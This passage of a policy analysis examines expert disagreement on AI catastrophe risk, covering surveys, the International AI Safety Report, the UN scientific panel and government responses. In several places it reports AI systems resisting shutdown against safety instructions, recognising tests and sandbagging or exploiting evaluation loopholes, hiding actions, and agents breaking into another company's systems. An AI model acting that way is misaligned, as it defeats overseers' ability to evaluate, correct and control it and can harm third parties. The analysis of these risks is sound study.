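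Field also found that many of his respondents were skilled in machine learning but did not know basic ideas from AI safety, and that those who knew least were also the least worried. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. But his survey cannot show that learning about AI safety makes people worried, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. The sceptics in the institute's study remained sceptical after hearing the arguments at length.

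### How small differences become large ones

Many arguments about catastrophe involve several steps that must all happen. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the probability of an AI catastrophe, or "p(doom)" in the field's slang, into components in this way. The simpler version below uses invented numbers, and each probability after the first assumes that the previous step has happened.

| Step | Worried expert | Sceptical expert |
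|---|---|---|
| Developers build AI that outperforms people at nearly all work this century | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| People lose control of such a system | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| The loss of control leads to a catastrophe | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| All three | 0.072, or about 7% | 0.00075, or under 0.1% |

The two experts differ by at most a factor of six on any step, but their final answers differ by a factor of 96. Neither is unreasonable on any step, and both think that people will probably keep control. A minister who sees only the final figures might conclude that one of the experts is incompetent.

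Splitting the problem into parts does not make the answer reliable. Adding more steps, each with a modest probability, can make any disaster look negligible, and considering only one route to catastrophe gives too low a figure if there are several. *The Economics of p(doom)* illustrates various experts' opinions but does not test them, because it offers only rough scenarios that fit the totals they had already announced, from LeCun's 0 per cent to nearly 100 per cent for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy.

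### Are these probabilities any use?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physical theory and observation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither comparable past events nor an established theory, so they can rely only on their own judgement.

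Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record does not solve this problem. Superforecasters earn their reputation on questions that are settled within months or a few years, which tells us little about their skill at estimating a small chance of something that has never happened. Nobody can check afterwards whether 1 per cent was a better answer than 0.01 per cent. They also object on grounds of legitimacy, because a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and a forecaster's intuition is not one. They still favour AI policies that would be useful whichever forecast turned out to be right.

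Hinton partly agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the risk can't be reliably estimated. "Nobody knows how to estimate it," he told the BBC, but he added that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. His other well-known figure, about 50 per cent, is not limited to ten years, so the two need not conflict. He concludes from the uncertainty that people should be cautious, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base restrictions on such estimates.

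They make a strong case against treating any of these figures as a measurement, but the lack of a reliable estimate is not evidence that the risk is low.

### When would it come?

In the AI Impacts surveys, respondents estimate when there will be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined estimate was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in 2022, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. It then fell to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest survey.

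Those dates depend heavily on the question. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the combined answer was 2098, 56 years later than the date for machines doing every task better than people. A machine that could do every task better could presumably do every job, and AI Impacts cannot fully explain the gap. Individual experts also disagreed widely. In 2023 the middle half of their dates for the two questions ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120.

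*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a standing panel of experts now run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its co-authors include Narayanan and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for his research on superforecasters. In April and May 2026 the panel considered artificial general intelligence, which the institute defined as AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that it existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

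The panel was predicting what its own members would say, which is not quite the same as predicting what AI will do. Experts had estimated that 23 per cent of panel members would judge in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid, but an earlier report by the institute presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the text after criticism, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

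Other experts think the danger is very close. Chan and colleagues write that, on some tentative extrapolations, AI could by mid-2028 automate research projects that last months. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, estimated in September 2026 that AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of killing all humans within the next decade (L.A. Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Christiano now sees a meaningful risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

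Researchers don't even agree on whether artificial general intelligence already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 of them, as described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 22 per cent said that artificial general intelligence already existed, and 4 per cent said that nobody could ever build it. The poll is too small to measure opinion in the field, but it shows how loosely people use the term.

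### What would prevent it?

Experts agree more on research than on restrictions. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 72 per cent wanted more work on AI safety. When asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the future, 34 per cent chose a faster one, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the existing pace. The share who wanted a much slower pace rose from 5 to 9 per cent. The survey predates the 2026 debate, in which the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both spoke in favour of slowing down.

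People who give similar odds can also disagree about what to do. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of extinction to a coin toss. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that he thinks companies exaggerate their need to coordinate and that each could stop on its own. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance at 10 per cent or more and stays at the company because he believes his work reduces it.

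Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how much of their research AI has taken over, so that officials could detect an acceleration early. They also call for ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, though they leave largely open how likely one is. A sceptic could support the reporting requirement without accepting their forecast. A limit on development is harder to agree on because it has drawbacks even if the danger never appears, and LeCun or Kapoor would see little benefit to outweigh them.

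The 272 specialists in the study expected practical safeguards to make AI's harms less severe. Even with these safeguards, they thought catastrophic harm from several causes, including weapons and cyberattacks, would be more than 10 per cent likely. Their answers support doing more than companies do now, but do not identify a particular limit that states could write into a treaty.

### Why have the experts not converged?

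*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that, without past cases, risk estimates rest mainly on theoretical arguments and expert judgement, and that there is no standard method for calculating them. Ozone researchers had no past cases either when Molina and Rowland published their hypothesis, but they could test the chlorine reaction in a laboratory and put it into a model. AI researchers have no accepted model of how a system's abilities could lead to a loss of control. When their estimates differ, they cannot trace the difference to a disputed measurement, as ozone modellers often could.

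The systems also change faster than researchers can study them. METR, which tests AI systems, found in an experiment that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down. When it tried to study tools from late 2025, programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on because they did not want to do their usual tasks without AI. The blog Planned Obsolescence uses this example to explain why careful research falls behind. The answers in the AI Impacts survey were more than 18 months old when they were published. In that time, AI systems went from assisting programmers at the leading companies to writing most of the code.

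New evidence does not always lead people to agree, because they interpret it differently. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters considered when governments might first restrict a dangerous model. Anthropic had just voluntarily held back its Mythos model. Some forecasters took this as a sign that AI had reached a dangerous level and that restrictions would follow soon. Others thought governments would have less reason to act if companies restrained themselves.

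Financial interests complicate the dispute but do not explain it. An AI company may gain from warnings that make its product sound powerful and lose from warnings that lead to regulation. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, asked whether talk of extinction is marketing, recommended suspicion because the company pays her. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, says executives express fear in private but sound calm in the press, which is the opposite of using fear as marketing. Sceptics can have financial interests too. LeCun spent years as chief AI scientist at Meta, which gives away some of its models and would lose if this were restricted. He has since founded a company to develop an alternative to language models. Campaigners against AI depend on public alarm for donations and book sales.

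These interests make it harder for an official to know whom to trust, particularly when the companies hold so much of the evidence, but they don't prove that anyone's argument is wrong.

### Is climate science really more united?

People often contrast this dispute with the agreement among climate scientists, but the two usually concern different questions. The figure of 97 per cent comes from a 2013 study by John Cook and colleagues, who read the abstracts of nearly 12,000 papers. About a third of the abstracts took a position on whether people were causing global warming, and 97 per cent of those said that they were. The figure measures agreement about the cause of warming, not about how likely the worst outcomes are.

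Climate scientists also disagree about those outcomes. In a 2009 study, Elmar Kriegler and colleagues asked 43 experts about five possible tipping points, including the melting of the Greenland ice sheet and the collapse of a major Atlantic current. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a small further change causes a large and often irreversible one. The experts answered with ranges, many of them wide, and disagreed sharply about some events.

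Kriegler and colleagues calculated from these answers that the chance of crossing at least one of the five tipping points was at least 16 per cent if the world warmed to two to four degrees above its 2000 level, and at least 56 per cent if it warmed by more than four. So experts can disagree about an extreme risk and still give governments a minimum figure. A similar exercise for AI would produce a minimum close to zero, because some respondents rule out a catastrophe.

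AI catastrophe is therefore more fairly compared with climate tipping points, and that comparison makes the disagreement among AI experts look less unusual. But climate scientists who disagree about the Atlantic current accept the same physics, and they can study ice cores and sediments that record past abrupt changes. Hinton and LeCun disagree on the more basic question of whether a very intelligent machine would resist human control at all.

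Scientists took a long time to agree even on the cause of global warming. The blog Planned Obsolescence notes that Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, 94 years before the first IPCC report. It argues that the evidence on AI will probably never be as solid as the evidence on greenhouse gases. According to the blog, AI researchers could still agree on enough to justify serious technical standards, and could do so far sooner than climate scientists did, because they can test each new generation of AI systems.

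## Have the international AI reports given governments a shared picture of the risk?

Two international bodies now review the evidence on AI for governments. The International AI Safety Report published its first findings in 2024, and a UN panel of 40 experts followed in 2026. Both treat loss of control as a real possibility, but neither estimates how likely it is. Governments therefore have a common account of the evidence, much as the ozone negotiators had in 1986. But they do not yet have a shared picture of the risk, because governments do not approve either body's text and experts still disagree about the worst outcomes.

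### How the International AI Safety Report describes the disagreement

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 asked for a review of research on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of tasks. Yoshua Bengio chairs the review. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal.

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), published in May 2024 with 75 contributors, described loss of control as a situation in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain AI agents, even when they are clearly causing harm. An agent is an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision. Experts broadly agreed that the systems of the time posed "no significant loss of control risk", but they disagreed about future systems. Some found a loss of control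 implausible, some thought it likely, and some saw it as a "low-likelihood" risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe. The contributors called the overall likelihood "highly contentious".

Most of the evidence in 2024 was theoretical. In mathematical models, many idealised agents that plan well enough would resist interference and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. But most of these models assumed that the agent's goal was random, whereas developers can influence the goals of a real system. Experiments gave the theory only weak support. The contributors also noted that an irreversible loss of control would not necessarily be catastrophic. Computer viruses have spread for decades, and nobody can fully remove them, but the internet still works.

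Bengio's interim report gives two reasons for the disagreement. Researchers had no agreed method for estimating the likelihood of a loss of control, and they had "differing expectations about the steps society will take" to limit the risks. The second reason is a problem for the view that governments should wait for experts to agree, because the experts' estimates depend partly on what they expect governments to do. Two researchers with identical views of the technology will give different odds of a loss of control if only one of them expects governments to restrict dangerous systems.

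The first full report followed in January 2025. Bengio (2025), *International AI Safety Report*, still found broad consensus that existing systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control, but said that opinion on the likelihood of this happening in the next several years "varies greatly". Experts in the middle of that range now saw a "modest-likelihood" risk instead of a low-likelihood one. This is a small change in wording, and nobody had counted how many experts held each view in either year. The report also repeated the interim version's admission that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

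The evidence changed before the 2025 report was published. The writers finished on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI then announced test results for a new model, o3, that included a breakthrough in abstract reasoning. Bengio had until recently thought such a breakthrough was out of reach. He added a note to the report warning readers that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written.

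The team issued two short updates in late 2025, partly because a yearly report was too slow. The October update covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk, including the difficulty of monitoring and controlling AI systems. The November update covered technical safeguards. Neither update settled the dispute about how likely a catastrophe is.

By February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) were more worried about whether anyone could detect the danger. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they still judged that existing systems could not bring about a loss of control. But they listed a new problem among the year's main developments. It had become more common for AI models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so "dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment". This weakens the reassuring half of the earlier findings,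 because the claim that existing systems are too limited to be dangerous depends on tests that measure their limits correctly.

The 2026 edition also drops the admission of continuing disagreement from its introductory note, but that does not mean the experts had come to agree. Sayash Kapoor, who regards AI as a normal technology, helped to write both full reports, and Arvind Narayanan and Geoffrey Hinton advised on both. The 2026 edition distinguishes risks that already cause documented harm from others that "remain more uncertain but could be severe if they materialise". It also states that AI progress before 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. People who disagree as much as Hinton and Narayanan can accept that statement, but it gives a minister little idea of which future to plan for.

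### The UN panel and its first brief

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It later appointed the panel's 40 members, who serve in their personal capacity and include two from the United States and two from China. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel. Its task is to document scientific consensus and disagreement, and to inform policy without recommending any.

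The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* appeared in July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first UN dialogue on governing AI. UN officials presented it as a common scientific starting point for the meeting. The secretary-general, António Guterres, said the world "cannot govern what it cannot understand". His statement is close to the third link in the claim about AI, that governments do not accept limits without a shared picture of the risk.

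An assembly of governments had appointed the panel's experts, who came from every region. The experts agreed that the gap between AI's capabilities and the means of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They found that nobody has a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory experiments, AI systems had broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The experts declared broad agreement with the findings, although none had to endorse every point.

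The panel recorded this consensus more fully than the disagreement. The preliminary report gives a range of economic forecasts, from a productivity gain of under 1 per cent over ten years to a scenario in which output rises about tenfold. It gives no similar range of views on loss of control and does not mention that Yann LeCun and other researchers dismiss the danger as implausible. The panel's examples of subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions included jobs, productivity and the use of AI to make biological weapons. They did not include loss of control, although the panel described keeping agents controllable as an unsolved problem.

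The General Assembly also limited the panel to non-military uses of AI. The panel's work therefore will not cover the main concern of a government that fears what a rival's armed forces might do with AI.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computer systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a brief on the incident in September. In the press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal they did not intend, it could act on that goal, and nothing in its surroundings prevented this. He said that all three conditions had now come together in a real system instead of a laboratory.

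The panel kept what the incident showed separate from what might happen later. Its brief "does not predict severe loss of control", but the panel also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. Bengio's 2024 interim report described what various experts believed, whereas the panel stated what the evidence allows anyone to conclude. A sceptic and someone who expects disaster could both accept the panel's wording without changing their forecasts. This makes it easy for governments to agree on the wording, but leaves open how much they should give up to avoid the danger.

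The UN panel offered two interpretations of the incident. The obvious one was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The graver one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they are doing. These call for different policies, because companies could address carelessness by securing their tests better, but better security might fail against agents that can understand it and plan around it.

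The table shows how the wording changed over these two years.

| Document | On existing systems | On future systems |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | "No significant loss of control risk" | Likelihood "highly contentious" |
| First full report, January 2025 | They lack the capabilities | Opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly" |
| Second full report, February 2026 | They still lack the capabilities, but tests may miss dangerous ones | Uncertain, but could be severe |
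| UN preliminary report, July 2026 | Growing evidence that agents sometimes violate instructions | The risk "grows significantly" as systems gain agency |
| UN brief, September 2026 | No assurance that people can reliably control agents today | No prediction of a severe case, and no reassurance |

The statements now express more concern, but the meaning of loss of control has changed too. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda that scientists from several countries drew up, used the term for systems that escape human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The UN panel's definition requires only that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system, which could include a failure that engineers ended within days. Experts may agree that such failures are a real danger and still disagree about whether people could lose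 control permanently.

The two bodies are also not independent of each other. Bengio leads both, and at least four other members of the UN panel had worked on the safety report as writers, advisers or government nominees. The panel also cites the 2026 safety report repeatedly. When the two agree, it is partly because the same people read the same research.

The two bodies cover the existence of the hazard best of the five things on which experts can agree. They also describe much of the mechanism, including the abilities an AI system would need and the ways it might deceive its testers. They give no probability or date for a catastrophe, and because both avoid recommending policy, they do not say which limit would prevent one. By Haas's standard, the account of the mechanism matters more to officials than the lack of a probability. For anyone drafting a treaty, the lack of advice on prevention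 is probably the bigger gap.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues wrote the 2026 report to help governments with what they call the evidence dilemma. AI develops quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may commit to measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Limits agreed early can become outdated. In 2023, a limit on the computing power that companies use to train a model would have seemed sensible, because developers improved their models mainly by training them on more computers. Bengio and colleagues report that progress increasingly comes from techniques applied after the initial training, such as letting a model compute for longer before it answers. A treaty that counted only the initial training would already miss part of what makes new systems powerful,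 and states would need to agree on a correction.

Waiting is a problem because AI changes faster than researchers can report on it. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI agents can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks become three to eight times longer within a year. An IPCC assessment takes at least five years, so an AI report on that schedule would describe long-outdated systems.

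AI also poses problems of measurement that climate scientists do not face. The UN panel lists several:

- Developers know far more about their systems than outsiders do, and government experts mostly see the test data that companies choose to share.
- A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training, so a high score may say little about how it handles new questions.
- The best models get nearly every answer right on a growing number of tests, which therefore cannot distinguish a very capable model from an even more capable one.
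- Some models can recognise a test and may deliberately do worse on it. A glacier does not melt more slowly because someone is measuring it.

The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and describes three partial remedies. Testers can keep their questions private and replace fixed tests with realistic tasks. Researchers can study a model's internal workings for signs of dishonesty, provided the developer gives them access. Companies and regulators can track how systems behave after release, for example by collecting accident reports. Each remedy needs money or access that independent researchers often lack.

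A minister who wants a treaty can cite the danger of waiting, and one who opposes it can cite the danger of acting on weak evidence, so the dilemma does not settle whether governments should act. It does undermine the advice to wait for scientific agreement before doing anything, because agreement may come only after the harm. But governments may still wait for consensus even if waiting is unwise, so the dilemma does not show that the four-link claim is wrong.

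### Independence or government approval?

Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI, modelled on the IPCC, in 2018, well before chatbots made the subject famous. It began work in 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, which ran expert projects but never had the IPCC's standing. In October 2023 a group including Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, proposed an international panel on AI safety. It would have assessed the evidence regularly and left policy to others.

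The two bodies that now exist borrow the idea of a scientific assessment from the IPCC but leave out government approval.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | Governments and observers nominate them, and an elected bureau selects them | Bengio leads an independent writing team, and governments nominate only an advisory panel | The General Assembly appoints the members |
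| Who approves the text | Governments approve the summary line by line | The writers decide, after comments from the advisory panel and other reviewers | The members decide, and the UN has no right of approval |
| How authors state confidence | A scale of words with fixed meanings | Mostly in prose, with some forecasts | In prose, with a declaration of broad consensus |

Independence has made the AI reports quicker to produce and harder to weaken. Bengio and his team produced the interim version in about six months, which they could hardly have done if every government could contest every sentence. The panel's brief on the OpenAI incident also came out within weeks. No state had the power to keep a line out of the AI reports, as Saudi Arabia did with one about fossil fuels in an IPCC summary.

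Bengio and the secretariat tried to reach consensus on the interim report with the experts whom governments had nominated. Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, thought its tone was "excessively negative" and warned that this might lead policymakers to take it less seriously. Bengio kept the text and printed the objection at the end of the report. Delegates to the IPCC can also put a dissent on record, but the panel usually looks for wording that everyone will accept.

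The opposing argument is that governments ignore reports they did not help approve. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chairman, defended its approval procedure on similar grounds. The AI reports do not commit governments to anything, and each carries a disclaimer that it does not represent any government's views, so a minister can welcome a report and then disregard it. A government can also withdraw from the process with little consequence. An official of the US Commerce Department sat on the advisory panel for the first two versions, but the 2026 version does not list the United States among the countries that nominated experts.

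Even supportive governments read the same findings differently. In their forewords to the 2026 report, the British minister for AI stresses trust, adoption and economic growth, while India's technology minister writes about fair access to computing power and data. In a United Nations announcement, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, praised the UN panel for creating "a shared scientific language", but he was speaking of AI's unequal benefits, not catastrophe.

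Many governments also cannot check the reports' findings. The UN panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most advanced AI models. They have to take the reports on trust, which Bolin argued depends on taking part in the assessments.

Line-by-line government approval of the reports would probably strengthen a shared picture of the risk, but the climate record gives little reason to think it would produce a treaty. The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for developed countries. The IPCC's findings were much firmer by the time of the Paris Agreement, yet national targets under that agreement are not legally binding. For AI, faster publication by independent scientists therefore seems more valuable than government approval. Governments could still commit themselves to the findings they accept by adopting a short joint statement after publication.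 They signed a similar declaration at Bletchley Park, acknowledging that AI might cause catastrophic harm, but they did so before the first report was written.

The AI bodies could copy how the IPCC expresses confidence without letting governments edit the text. When the interim report says that "some experts" think a loss of control is likely, a reader cannot tell whether this means one expert in fifty or one in two. Besides giving probabilities, IPCC authors can state how strong their evidence is, as they did in 2021 for an extreme rise in sea level. Authors on AI have no sound way to choose a number, so a scale of probabilities would not help them. They could instead write that a permanent loss of control cannot be ruled out, and rate the evidence for each step that leads to it.

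### Are AI safety researchers an epistemic community?

Governments might get a shared picture of the risk from a network of experts instead of a formal assessment. Two studies treat AI researchers as such a network. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Haydn Belfield (2020) reviewed six years of campaigns by AI researchers and engineers over how companies and governments use their work. He attributed their successes to a shared culture and to the bargaining power their scarce skills gave them. But Haas did not think experts persuade governments through bargaining power. A company can give in because it fears losing its engineers, without being convinced of the danger.

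In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied a narrower group, the people who work on preventing AI catastrophes. They call this group an epistemic community and trace its ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and to longtermism, the view that the distant future matters greatly. They are critical of the group and examine how it recruits members and produces knowledge. Haas's definition of an epistemic community is stricter and has four parts.

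AI safety researchers largely meet the condition of shared values. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and several hundred other researchers signed it. Leading Chinese computer scientists, including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, have also signed joint warnings at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, so these values are not confined to one Western movement.

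The extinction statement does not show that researchers share causal beliefs, because it leaves out how AI would cause extinction. Bengio's interim report notes that the statement does not mention loss of control. The Dialogues have been more specific. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their developers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives a similar list of abilities that could undermine human control, and adds that researchers must find out how often, and why, systems use them against their developers' wishes. These researchers broadly agree on which abilities to watch for, but they agree less on whether those abilities would lead to a catastrophe.

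The case is weakest on **shared tests of validity**. Members of an epistemic community must agree on what evidence would prove them wrong. Ahmed and colleagues describe a field that relies on forecasts, online forums and prize competitions as well as conventional research, and many computer scientists would not accept a forecast as a finding. The Singapore agenda reports that experts have reached no consensus on how likely a loss of control is. Its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), still lists assessing that risk as a subject that needs more research. Experiments on deception and shutdown are starting to provide common tests, but researchers dispute what laboratory behaviour implies about the outside world.

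The researchers broadly share the goal of getting governments to treat catastrophic risk as urgent. In September 2025 a group of scientists and public figures called for an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. A month later Hinton, Bengio and many others called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work, until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The ban would reverse the usual burden of proof, because scientists would have to agree that development was safe before it went ahead, instead of having to agree that it was dangerous before governments restricted it. But many safety researchers work at companies trying to build such systems, and these researchers prefer testing and safeguards to a ban.

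By Haas's definition, AI safety researchers are at most a partly formed epistemic community, but they have begun to enter government, as Haas would expect of a fully formed one. Paul Christiano, for example, stopped advising on the interim report to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. These researchers may therefore influence policy before they agree on how to test their own claims, whereas the ozone scientists already had common tests in 1987.

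### The divide with AI ethics, and the ties to industry

Researchers in AI ethics study harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers, and many of them reject the focus on extinction. When an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that it distracted from the harm companies were already causing. They attributed the danger to those companies' decisions, not to machines that acquire goals of their own. AI ethics researchers and those who focus on extinction therefore disagree about causes as well as values, so they do not belong to one epistemic community. Mai'a Cross's work suggests that their conflicting advice would make it harder for either group to persuade governments.

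The international reports have partly bridged the divide between present and future harms, but they have also partly formalized it. The first two versions of the safety report covered bias, privacy and copyright alongside loss of control. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues limited the report to risks from the most advanced AI and left many other topics to bodies such as the UN panel. The panel's own report covers sexual deepfakes, bias against minority languages and loss of control. Governments that read it can consider both kinds of harm, although one with limited time might prefer to start with those its voters already complain about.

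Ethics researchers and safety researchers agree more on remedies than on dangers. The UN panel warns that, without independent testing like that for medicines and aircraft, the public depends largely on developers' goodwill. An ethics researcher worried about biased hiring software and a safety researcher worried about deceptive agents could both support such testing. They would have more trouble agreeing on a treaty that limited only the most powerful future systems, because it would do little about the harms that ethics researchers study.

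Ties to industry make safety researchers easier to dismiss. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction while their companies competed to build more capable AI. Ahmed and colleagues emphasise that the safety community spans technology companies, universities and policy organisations, and that the field has attracted a lot of money. These ties don't make the warnings false, but part of an expert's authority comes from having no stake in the answer, and an official can reasonably ask whether a company's warning is meant to bring about rules that its smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

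To avoid conflicts of interest, Bengio accepted no private-sector input for the interim report, although the writers cited research by companies. He invited industry submissions for the next edition because companies had driven most of the recent advances and also researched the risks. By 2026 the reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, while the independent writers kept the final say.

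The companies' control of the evidence is a harder problem than their comments on a draft. CFC manufacturers could pay for research on the ozone layer, but they could not stop other scientists from measuring it. According to the UN panel, private companies produced 91 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025, and companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems. An independent expert who suspects that a model is dangerous may need the developer's permission to test it.

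## Did expert disagreement hold governments back?

Governments that have refused international limits on AI have seldom cited disagreement among experts as their reason. They have talked more about economic growth, competition with China and who should make the rules. Since 2023, many of them have also accepted in writing that AI could do catastrophic harm, yet they have offered only declarations and voluntary pledges. Both facts count against the view that expert disagreement was the main obstacle. But the record is short, and disagreement may have reduced the pressure on ministers to act, even if they never mentioned it.

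### What the record should show

If expert disagreement was holding governments back, we would expect to see four things:

1. Officials who refuse limits cite the disagreement, or the uncertainty behind it.
2. Governments that accept the risk of a catastrophe support binding rules against it.
3. Governments move towards limits as scientific assessments become firmer.
4. States agree on limits sooner for comparable technologies whose dangers experts do not dispute.

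None of these tests is decisive alone. Officials do not always give their real reasons, and a government may believe in a danger but expect a rival to block any treaty. The tests are still useful because other explanations imply different results. If rivalry between the United States and China were the main obstacle, for example, American officials would cite China as a reason, and a firmer scientific assessment would change little.

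### Do officials cite scientific uncertainty?

Rishi Sunak came close to saying that expert disagreement held his government back. In a speech in October 2023, a week before he hosted the Bletchley summit as British prime minister, he said that some experts thought AI would never threaten human survival. He also asked how governments could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". But he had first said that Britain would not rush to regulate because it believed in innovation, which would have been a reason to wait even if every expert had agreed.

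California is a better example, although it is a state, not a country. In September 2024 its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. He agreed that the state should not wait for a disaster, but objected that the bill did not rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He then asked a group of experts for a report, and a year later he signed a law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The four-link claim predicts this sequence. But the second law required much less of companies, so we can't tell whether Newsom was persuaded by the experts or by the lighter requirements.

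The American government has mostly argued on grounds other than expert disagreement. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* recounts that the United States opposed international governance of AI at a Security Council debate that September, a day before the UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any centralised control of AI by international bodies. Campaigners had published their call for red lines two days earlier, and his statement left little hope that the United States would support it.

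The American position was much the same a year later. Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. He said the United States was well ahead of China and would stay there, and that he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Kratsios opposed a global regulator the next day and urged governments to develop their own expertise, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). None of these arguments relies on a dispute among scientists.

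Doubt about the danger does appear in the American case. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said in August 2025 that the "doomer" forecasts had been wrong because AI had not made the sudden leap they described. A president who believes this has less reason to give up a lead over China. But Sacks was already confident that the danger was exaggerated, so he was not waiting for experts to agree.

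American actions towards the scientific assessments are better evidence than the speeches. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the 40 members of its scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. American diplomats called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. A government that hesitated because experts disagreed should have welcomed a body whose job was to establish what they agreed on. Opposition to the UN's involvement is probably not the full explanation, because the United States was also not among the countries that nominated experts to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which the UN does not run.

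*We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the London defence institute RUSI, reports that when Britain refused to sign the declaration at the 2025 Paris summit, officials cited a lack of practical clarity on global governance in the text and concerns about national security. RUSI thinks the refusal could even be interpreted as a defence of the safety agenda Britain began at Bletchley. The refusal is therefore not evidence that Britain doubted the science.

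Officials could easily have cited expert disagreement in September 2026, when specialists and executives gave the Security Council conflicting views of AI's dangers. Yoshua Bengio told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent". Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked that summer, warned against "fear-based narratives". *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) quotes him as saying that the biggest risk was that a few companies and countries would have powerful AI while others did not. Press accounts of Kratsios's speech do not mention him citing this split.

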